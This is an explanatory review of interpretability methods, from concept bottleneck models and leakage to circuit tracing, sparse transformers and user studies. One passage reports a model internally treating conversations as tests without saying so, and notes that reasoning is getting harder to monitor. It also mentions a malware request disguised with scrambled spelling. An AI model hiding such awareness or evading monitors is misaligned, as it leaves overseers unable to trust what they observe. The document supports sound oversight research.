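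The first experiment requires deliberate tampering, but the conditions of the second could arise by accident, for example if most of a hospital's scans of sick patients come from one machine. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for estimating, after training, how much a prototype depends on properties such as hue and shape. Users of this interpretable model thus need a post-hoc explanation to understand what its similarity scores mean.

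### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of visual similarity. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. A first stage g predicts the concepts from the image x, and a second stage f predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). One model predicted the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another predicted a bird's species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Only the training images need concept labels.

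Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- **Independent.** Train g to predict the concepts, and separately train f on the true concepts.
- **Sequential.** Train g first, then train f on the concepts that g predicts.
- **Joint.** Train both together to minimise the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts.

| Model | Knee severity, typical error (scale 0–3) | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
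|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Unconstrained network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The unconstrained network does not predict concepts, so its last figure comes from linear models that Koh and colleagues later fitted to its internal numbers. For knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the unconstrained network. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists use the same concepts when they grade severity. For birds, the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

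The main advantage of a bottleneck is that an expert can correct it. Suppose f computes severity as 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs, and g has scored narrowing at 3 and spurs at 2, for a severity of 2.3. If a radiologist sees that the spurs are actually a flaw in the image and sets their score to 0, the prediction drops to 1.5. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In these experiments f was a small neural network, so a radiologist could test how it responds to a correction but couldn't read its weights as in the example. Corrections helped less when f was a linear model, and the team could not explain why.

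Bottlenecks can also protect against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The joint bottleneck had an error of 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for the unconstrained network. Each concept occurs in several species and therefore on several backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to the concept.

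### Leakage

A network can score a concept accurately without detecting the feature the concept names. In the bird data, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so a network can score "black wings" correctly from any clue to the species, such as the beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that learned concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Its evidence comes from saliency maps, which can mislead, but later experiments found the problem without them.

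The later work concerns leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry more information about the label than the true concepts do. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a bottleneck decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the team removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a model that used only their true values would be right half the time, but the bottleneck was right on 69% of test images.

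This happened even though the team trained the first stage without using the label. The concept scores were probabilities, and some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so the second stage could use small differences in the scores to help tell odd digits from even ones. Hinton and colleagues' student network learned about 3s in much the same way, from a teacher network's scores for images of other digits.

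Leakage is worse when an important concept is missing. In another test, the label was positive if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. Predicting the label from the true values of those two gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third condition. Someone interpreting that model would overestimate how much the two named concepts matter. Neither adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept nor removing correlations between the scores stopped the leakage.

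Leakage can also prevent corrections to the predicted concepts from reducing error. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in joint training on the knee data, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) concludes that the more information leaks, the less an overseer can tell about a model's reasoning.

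### Should developers remove leakage or use it?

The obvious fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to near 50%, as it should, on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

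Rounding discards the network's uncertainty, which can lower accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) recovers accuracy by modelling which concepts occur together. Suppose half of birds are mostly black and half are mostly pale. A black crown and a black throat each have probability 0.9 in a mostly black bird and 0.1 in a mostly pale one. Before anyone checks the crown, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a user confirms a black crown, the bird is mostly black with probability 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Correcting one concept therefore updates the others, whereas in a standard bottleneck it changes only the corrected concept.

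Park's model, which uses yes-or-no concepts, identified bird species with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for a bottleneck with rounded scores and 67.5% for one with probabilities. Park found no leakage in tests. These accuracies are lower than those of Koh and colleagues because the two studies trained their models differently, so comparing them doesn't show how far Park's model is from the best black box.

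Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a bottleneck designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of species. A second model, with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed units, identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. Its accuracy also rose when a user corrected the concepts, because its training penalized wrong predictions made with every concept set to its true value. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts that the first model weighted most heavily for a species were also among the second model's five most heavily weighted inputs.

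This shows that leakage doesn't have to prevent useful corrections. But the unnamed units account for most of the gain of nearly 26 points, and a user who reads the 22 concepts cannot see what those units contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, no model can fully explain its predictions in terms of concepts. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to a species, but the concept scores and weights of a bottleneck without leakage still fully explain how its second stage reached the model's answer.

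Leakage scores alone are not enough to choose a model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs and found the most leakage in ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution. An energy-based design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Adding a bottleneck after training

Few image collections come with concept labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add a bottleneck to a network that someone has already trained:

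1. Remove the network's last layer, so that it turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers.
2. For each concept, such as stripes, collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, from any dataset, and find the direction that best separates their embeddings.
3. Score a new image on the concept by how far its embedding extends in that direction.
4. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the label from these scores.

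How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the concepts suit the task. On one collection of skin lesions, a bottleneck using eight of dermatologists' own concepts recognised malignant lesions with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second collection, the AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.736, although the paper describes the bottleneck as matching the network there too. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%.

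Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version that adds a residual, a second linear model that uses the whole embedding to correct the bottleneck's mistakes. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that such a residual maintains performance but reduces faithfulness to the bottleneck, since part of each prediction bypasses the concepts.

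Vision-language models can supply the concepts without labelled images. CLIP, for example, turns pictures and text into embeddings that can be compared directly, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for stripes. With concepts from CLIP, the bottleneck reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without a residual. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also uses the language model GPT-3 to write the list of concepts, but recommends human labels for specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP is less reliable. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from the network first, then uses a multimodal language model to describe them.

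### Accurate predictions from nonsense concepts

High accuracy does not show that these concepts mean anything. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with words from an article on Roman law. Both versions still correctly classified more than 85% of the images in ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

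For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, a and b, and the right class depends only on a. Let the score for "jurisprudence" be 2a + b and the score for "record" be a − b. Adding the two scores gives 3a, so a linear second stage can recover a and classify perfectly. In general, two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the second stage can use the information in the embedding regardless of what the concepts mean.

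Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, likewise found that random concepts came close to real ones in accuracy. To check whether the concept scores were right, they used artificial pictures of shapes in 36 classes, for which they knew every true concept. They let each bottleneck learn its final stage as usual, then replaced that stage with the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts.

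| Source of the concept labels | Learned final stage | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3 (vision-language version) | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| A visually different set of labelled images | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector guided by text) | 100% | 4% |

The learned final stage had compensated for wrong concept scores in every row, so the test shows that accuracy alone cannot reveal such errors. Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out during training, but consistent ones, such as labelling every picture of water "boat", teach the network the wrong concept. The pictures in this test differ greatly from the natural photographs that vision-language models learn from, so the errors should be smaller on ordinary images.

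Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concept scores, which stops the two stages from collapsing into one. Nonsense concepts then reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. With sensible concepts, the bottleneck was right on 82.3% of images. Distillation from an unrestricted linear classifier on the same embeddings, which itself reached 91.3%, raised this to 85.5%. With the strongest image encoder they tried, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the unrestricted classifier 96.6%. But on Places365, a large collection of scenes, a bottleneck on an older encoder reached 35.4% and the unrestricted classifier 47.3%. They add that researchers still need to check the distilled models for leakage.

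*Concept Flow Models* (2026) makes leakage harder by arranging the concepts in a hierarchy, where each branching point uses only its own small set. If a single layer needs a certain number of random concepts to keep the classes apart, a hierarchy with m branching points needs about m times as many. However, this doesn't establish that the named concepts are correct.

### Route, Interpret, Repeat

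One set of rules may not suit every image. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, start from a trained black box and extract several readable models, which they call experts, each for a different share of the images. Their method, "Route, Interpret, Repeat", works as follows:

1. A selector looks at an image's concept scores and routes the image either to the first expert or onwards.
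2. The expert, trained to imitate the black box on the images it receives, predicts the class with logical rules about concepts.
3. The method subtracts the expert's outputs from the black box's, and retrains the black box's last layers to predict the difference on the remaining images. This gives a new, smaller task for a second selector and expert.
4. It repeats these steps until the experts cover at least 90% of images or the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70%. That network, the final residual, handles whatever is left.

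| Model | Birds, older network | Birds, newer network | Fluid around the lungs (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 88% | 92% | 0.91 |
| Sequential concept bottleneck | 65% | 86% | 0.79 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 76% | 85% | 0.81 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 85% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Experts, on the images they cover | 86% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Experts and final residual, all images | 84% | 90% | 0.86 |

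Ghosh and colleagues' claim that the experts do not compromise the black box's performance rests on figures that leave out the hardest images, the 2% to 10% that the experts pass on. The fair comparison is between the first and last rows, where the loss is 2 to 4 points for birds and 0.05 in AUC for the chest x-rays. The lead over ordinary bottlenecks may also be partly due to a weak baseline. On the older network, the sequential bottleneck was 23 points behind the black box, whereas Koh and colleagues' sequential bottleneck was about 7 points behind their own black box.

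The rules helped find faults. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which waterbirds usually appeared on water. It correctly classified 96% of waterbirds shown on water but only 67% of those shown on land. The experts' rules for a misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". After the team removed background information from the network and extracted new experts, accuracy on waterbirds was 89% to 91% on both backgrounds.

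### Do these models belong to either strategy?

Ghosh and colleagues want to blur the line between explaining a black box and building an interpretable model. The timing of training is a poor guide to whether their model and the others count as explanations or interpretable models. A post-hoc bottleneck comes after the network is trained, but once it replaces the network's last layer, the model uses the bottleneck's concept weights to compute its prediction. Like a distilled student, the bottleneck takes over prediction from the original network, but it still needs most of that network to compute the concept scores. ProtoPNet and Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks restrict the form of the model during training, as an interpretable model should, but they too depend on a first stage that nobody can interpret.

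Classifying each stage separately is more accurate. In all of these models, the first stage is a black box. The final stage is interpretable if it is a short sum or a few rules, and if its inputs mean what their labels suggest. Route, Interpret, Repeat adds selectors that are neural networks, so a user can read the rules an expert applied but cannot tell why the image went to that expert.

A black-box first stage matters less when people can check its output by eye. A dermatologist can judge whether a lesion has a bluish-white veil without understanding convolutional layers, and she can correct the score if it is wrong. She cannot check a residual this way because it gives her no named quantity to inspect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual mostly changed predictions when the bottleneck was wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are inadequate.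 When the residual changes a prediction, the concept weights explain only part of the result.

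## Does the choice change for large language models?

Words, unlike pixels, have meanings of their own, and a short list of weighted words can be enough to sort messages by topic. A large language model has the much harder task of giving a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a sequence. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

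None of the readable models described so far can predict the next word well in open-ended text. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with one row for every three-token sequence would need 1.25 × 10¹⁴ rows, and three tokens rarely contain enough information to answer a question. A GAM with one term per word would give "bank" the same effect in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Pairwise terms would help a little, but the right next word can depend on a whole paragraph. So for this task, no interpretable model is a serious candidate to compare with the best black box. Researchers instead try to make parts of the network readable, during or after training.

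### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which consist of neurons, process each token's list separately.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts by the outputs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept occurs at a time, later layers can distinguish the three. But someone who watches only the first neuron sees its output change for all three.

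A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a second network that converts the activations x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Researchers call these numbers features, although they are internal quantities and not items of input. A simple version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum of the feature activations

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the price of using more features. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could give each concept its own. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

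An autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not what the network does with them next. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it is a surrogate for that layer, produced by a kind of distillation.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a surrogate for all of a model's MLP layers and used it to trace single predictions. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, proceeded as follows:

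1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalised errors in those outputs and the use of many features.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and kept the original attention layers. They call the result a replacement model.
3. For each prompt they studied, they added error terms equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, and froze the attention patterns at their original values. On that prompt, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original.
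4. They drew a graph of how features affect each other. The contribution of one feature to another is its activation times the weight between them, and the contributions add up to the second feature's input.
5. They deleted the least influential parts of the graph, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the resulting account by changing activations in the original network.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features in the original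 network and activated California features instead, the output changed to "Sacramento".

### How much the surrogate captures

Without error terms, the replacement model is a poor copy of the original. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. They did not report the match rate for Haiku, whose 30-million-feature transcoder reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately (21.7% error, compared with 11.5% for the research model).

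The error terms partly address Rudin's objection that users cannot tell where a surrogate is wrong, because they show how much is missing on each prompt. For example, Haiku refused a request for malware that someone had disguised with scrambled spelling. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the team could see that they had no explanation of how the network recognised the request.

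Shortening a graph also leaves more unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of input to the graph's important parts that comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.58. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, their account covers only a small fraction of what the network does.

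Some failures do not show up as errors. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it cannot explain a prediction that depends mainly on them. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the option labelled B but did not show how the network had identified 1945 as correct.

The surrogate can also reach the right output through a different computation. Suppose the original computes B from A, and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can compute both B and C directly from A and match the original on every input. Switching off B then removes C in the original but not in the surrogate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true computation is known, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. There is preliminary evidence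 of similar discrepancies in real language models.

Tests on the original network can catch such mistakes. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the surrogate and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more useful for forming hypotheses than for deciding whether they are true.

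Such tests matter because an explanation can sound right without describing anything the network has learned. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as some saliency maps do. A random network would fail the test, because activating its supposed California features would not make it answer "Sacramento".

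### From complete explanations to narrower questions

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was making better progress translating internal activity into text. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

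*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions. Even so, in checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The team supported these findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

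Other researchers doubt that a surrogate is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI estimated that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, though it used weaker tools and an older model.

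If Cammarata is right, researchers can avoid errors that come from imitating the network. He acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders cannot check whether the findings apply to commercial models with unpublished designs. Naming every neuron would meet only part of Lipton's standard of decomposability, and a reader would still have to work out how a very large number of neurons act together.

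### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a network's connections readable. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

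To measure the benefit, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at a fixed target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) transformer that predicted code about equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

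The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

The team used a second circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the network averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. The team therefore expected the network to close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram,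 because the team predicted a failure on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

However, the team chose three tasks to study in detail because their circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They could only partly interpret the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), supports the wider claim. It tested single weights in sparse and dense models and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones.

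The disadvantage is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues found that making models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, but hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

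They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. The sparse model is a surrogate here, so it has to be judged by its fidelity to the dense model.

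### Concept bottlenecks for text

A less demanding constraint leaves most of the network unchanged and makes predictions pass through named concepts, as Koh and colleagues' models did for images. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a layer to a language model whose individual neurons learn specific concepts. An earlier design for classifying text needed GPT-4 to label the concepts. The newer method does not, and its developers applied it to collections of more than 500,000 texts. Classification is easier than open-ended writing because a limited list of concepts can cover most of what matters.

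The company Guide Labs attempted a general-purpose version. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains that an automatic system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its activations into known concepts, further concepts that it learned without labels, and a residual. The score of each possible next token y is then a sum:

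score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is that of the residual. Suppose the score for "goal" is 5, of which "football" contributes 3, an unlabelled concept 1.5 and the residual 0.5. Removing "football" at this stage lowers the score by exactly 3. The company says users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes, without retraining it.

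Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so a user can hide one word and measure how the score changes without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Calculating Shapley values often requires such unfamiliar inputs. But when either of two words is sufficient on its own, hiding just one still changes nothing, as in the OR bank example.

Guide Labs measured the loss in ability by training models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute. It reports that the layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance scales, and that the concepts became more accurate and accounted for more of the prediction as models grew. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the layer makes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison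 does not isolate the loss caused by the concepts, because the models also differed in training compute.

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, objects that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This cannot happen in the last step, because the score is a sum that includes each concept's contribution. The objection is stronger when applied to leakage, because the "football" variable might also carry information about the writer's gender. Guide Labs acknowledges this problem and does not claim that people can understand the whole model. The transformer that computes the concepts is still a black box, as in the image models, and contains nearly all the parameters.

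Concepts without labels are another gap, although people can sometimes name them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples including a concept for British spelling and one for the word "you" in six languages. Naming such concepts requires the same kind of inspection as naming the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Is a model's written reasoning an explanation?

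Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can affect the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. The text is useful evidence about the model, but it may leave out what most influenced the answer. As the Dallas example shows, a model can also carry out intermediate steps without writing them down. This is becoming more common. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

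### Comparing the price

The costs of these approaches differ in kind as well as in size.

| Approach | Largest model described | Main price | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A separate surrogate, plus expert time for each prompt | Attention patterns and error terms |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing, in training and use | Much of the behaviour beyond simple tasks |
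| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | 8 billion parameters | 4% of parameters and a small loss in ability | How the network computes the concepts |

Circuit tracing doesn't change the original model's accuracy or speed. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or a day on 160 of them, and use 6.9 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens took about 6.5 × 10²², so the transcoder needs roughly a tenth as much computation as training a model of similar size on that many tokens. Developers train the transcoder only once, but someone still has to interpret each graph, and most graphs did not give a satisfying account.

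The method also needs access to the network's weights, so outsiders can apply it to open models but not to closed commercial ones. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes several groups' versions of the method for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

Among language models designed to be readable, the loss in performance depends largely on how much of the computation people can follow. A concept layer reduces performance only slightly because it explains only the last step, whereas weight sparsity constrains every layer. The small loss reported for Steerling-8B therefore does not show that a fully readable language model would also lose little.

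*From Found to Designed* (2026) concludes that the better approach depends on the computing budget, the need to audit a model after training, and how far developers are willing to change its design. A company that has already trained a large model can explain it without training a new one. A company about to train a model could add a concept layer. Extrapolating from a model with 8 billion parameters, Guide Labs predicts that this layer would make up less than 1% of the parameters in a model the size of the leading ones.

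## Which strategy helps people judge predictions better?

People could follow an interpretable model, but only experiments can show whether they do and whether that helps them. In the best-known experiments, people could predict the output of a simple, readable model more easily than that of a hidden one, but the readable model did not improve their decisions and made them less likely to correct a large mistake by the model.

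### Four outcomes to keep apart

Suppose a parole board member sees a model's prediction together with its rules. Researchers can test whether she can predict the model's output for another prisoner, which they call forward simulation. They can also test whether she notices when the model is badly wrong, whether she follows it when it is right, and whether her final decisions are more accurate.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. If the model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a user who always follows it is also right in 80, even if she doesn't understand it. To do better, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces by overruling correct predictions. If she corrects 8 of the model's 20 mistakes and wrongly overrules 4 of its correct predictions, she is right in 84. An explanation that persuades users to follow the model every time would bring her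 back to 80, but it would help a colleague who was right in only 75.

### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same apartments, eight facts about each one and the same predictions. The experiments varied whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights.

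In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true prices. They then guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new apartments, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. One group had no model.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Its rule was easy to remember, since each square foot added $1,000 and each bathroom $350,000. But these participants followed their model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model would have helped, because on ordinary apartments people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone. A later analysis found that people who saw all eight weights were the least accurate at guessing the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest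 errors.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added value for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who could not, even though the weights showed the cause of the error. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high.

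Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. People who understood the model had also just correctly guessed the high price it would predict, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people gave their estimates without first guessing the model's prediction. The harm from visible weights returned, but it disappeared among participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Designers can therefore avoid this harm without hiding the model.

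The researchers themselves benefited from a readable model. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the model's weights and seeing where it would fail. An auditor with time to look for faults may also get more from visible weights than someone who has to price one apartment after another.

### School and property workers

The apartment experiments did not include post-hoc explanations. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared both strategies. The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing, so participants knew the field but were not modellers. The school workers saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the property workers saw ones that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one black box, with or without SHAP values,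 and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression.

Participants had to predict a model's output for one student or house, and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. There was no statistically significant difference between the black boxes and the interpretable models on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. They had the most trouble with trees when naming the most important feature. At most 30 of the 76 people who saw the housing tree chose the same feature, compared with 71 of the 84 who saw the linear model. Many people picked the feature at the top or bottom of the tree, although the instructions had told them how important each feature was.

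These results do not show that black boxes are as easy to understand as interpretable models. Each participant did each task only once per model, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. All participants received a ranking of the features, so they could name the most important one without following the model's computation. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people misread the question about the most important feature as asking about the individual student or house.

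The study also found that the best black box was right about one percentage point more often than the best interpretable model in both fields. On housing, 85% of the houses that XGBoost ranked in the top quarter were actually expensive, compared with 78% for the decision tree. This measure matters when inspectors can visit only a quarter of the houses. Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box can be both the most accurate and the most explainable option. However, participants used a random forest, which also scored 78% on this measure, so the study didn't test how well people understood the more accurate XGBoost model.

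### Rules or weights?

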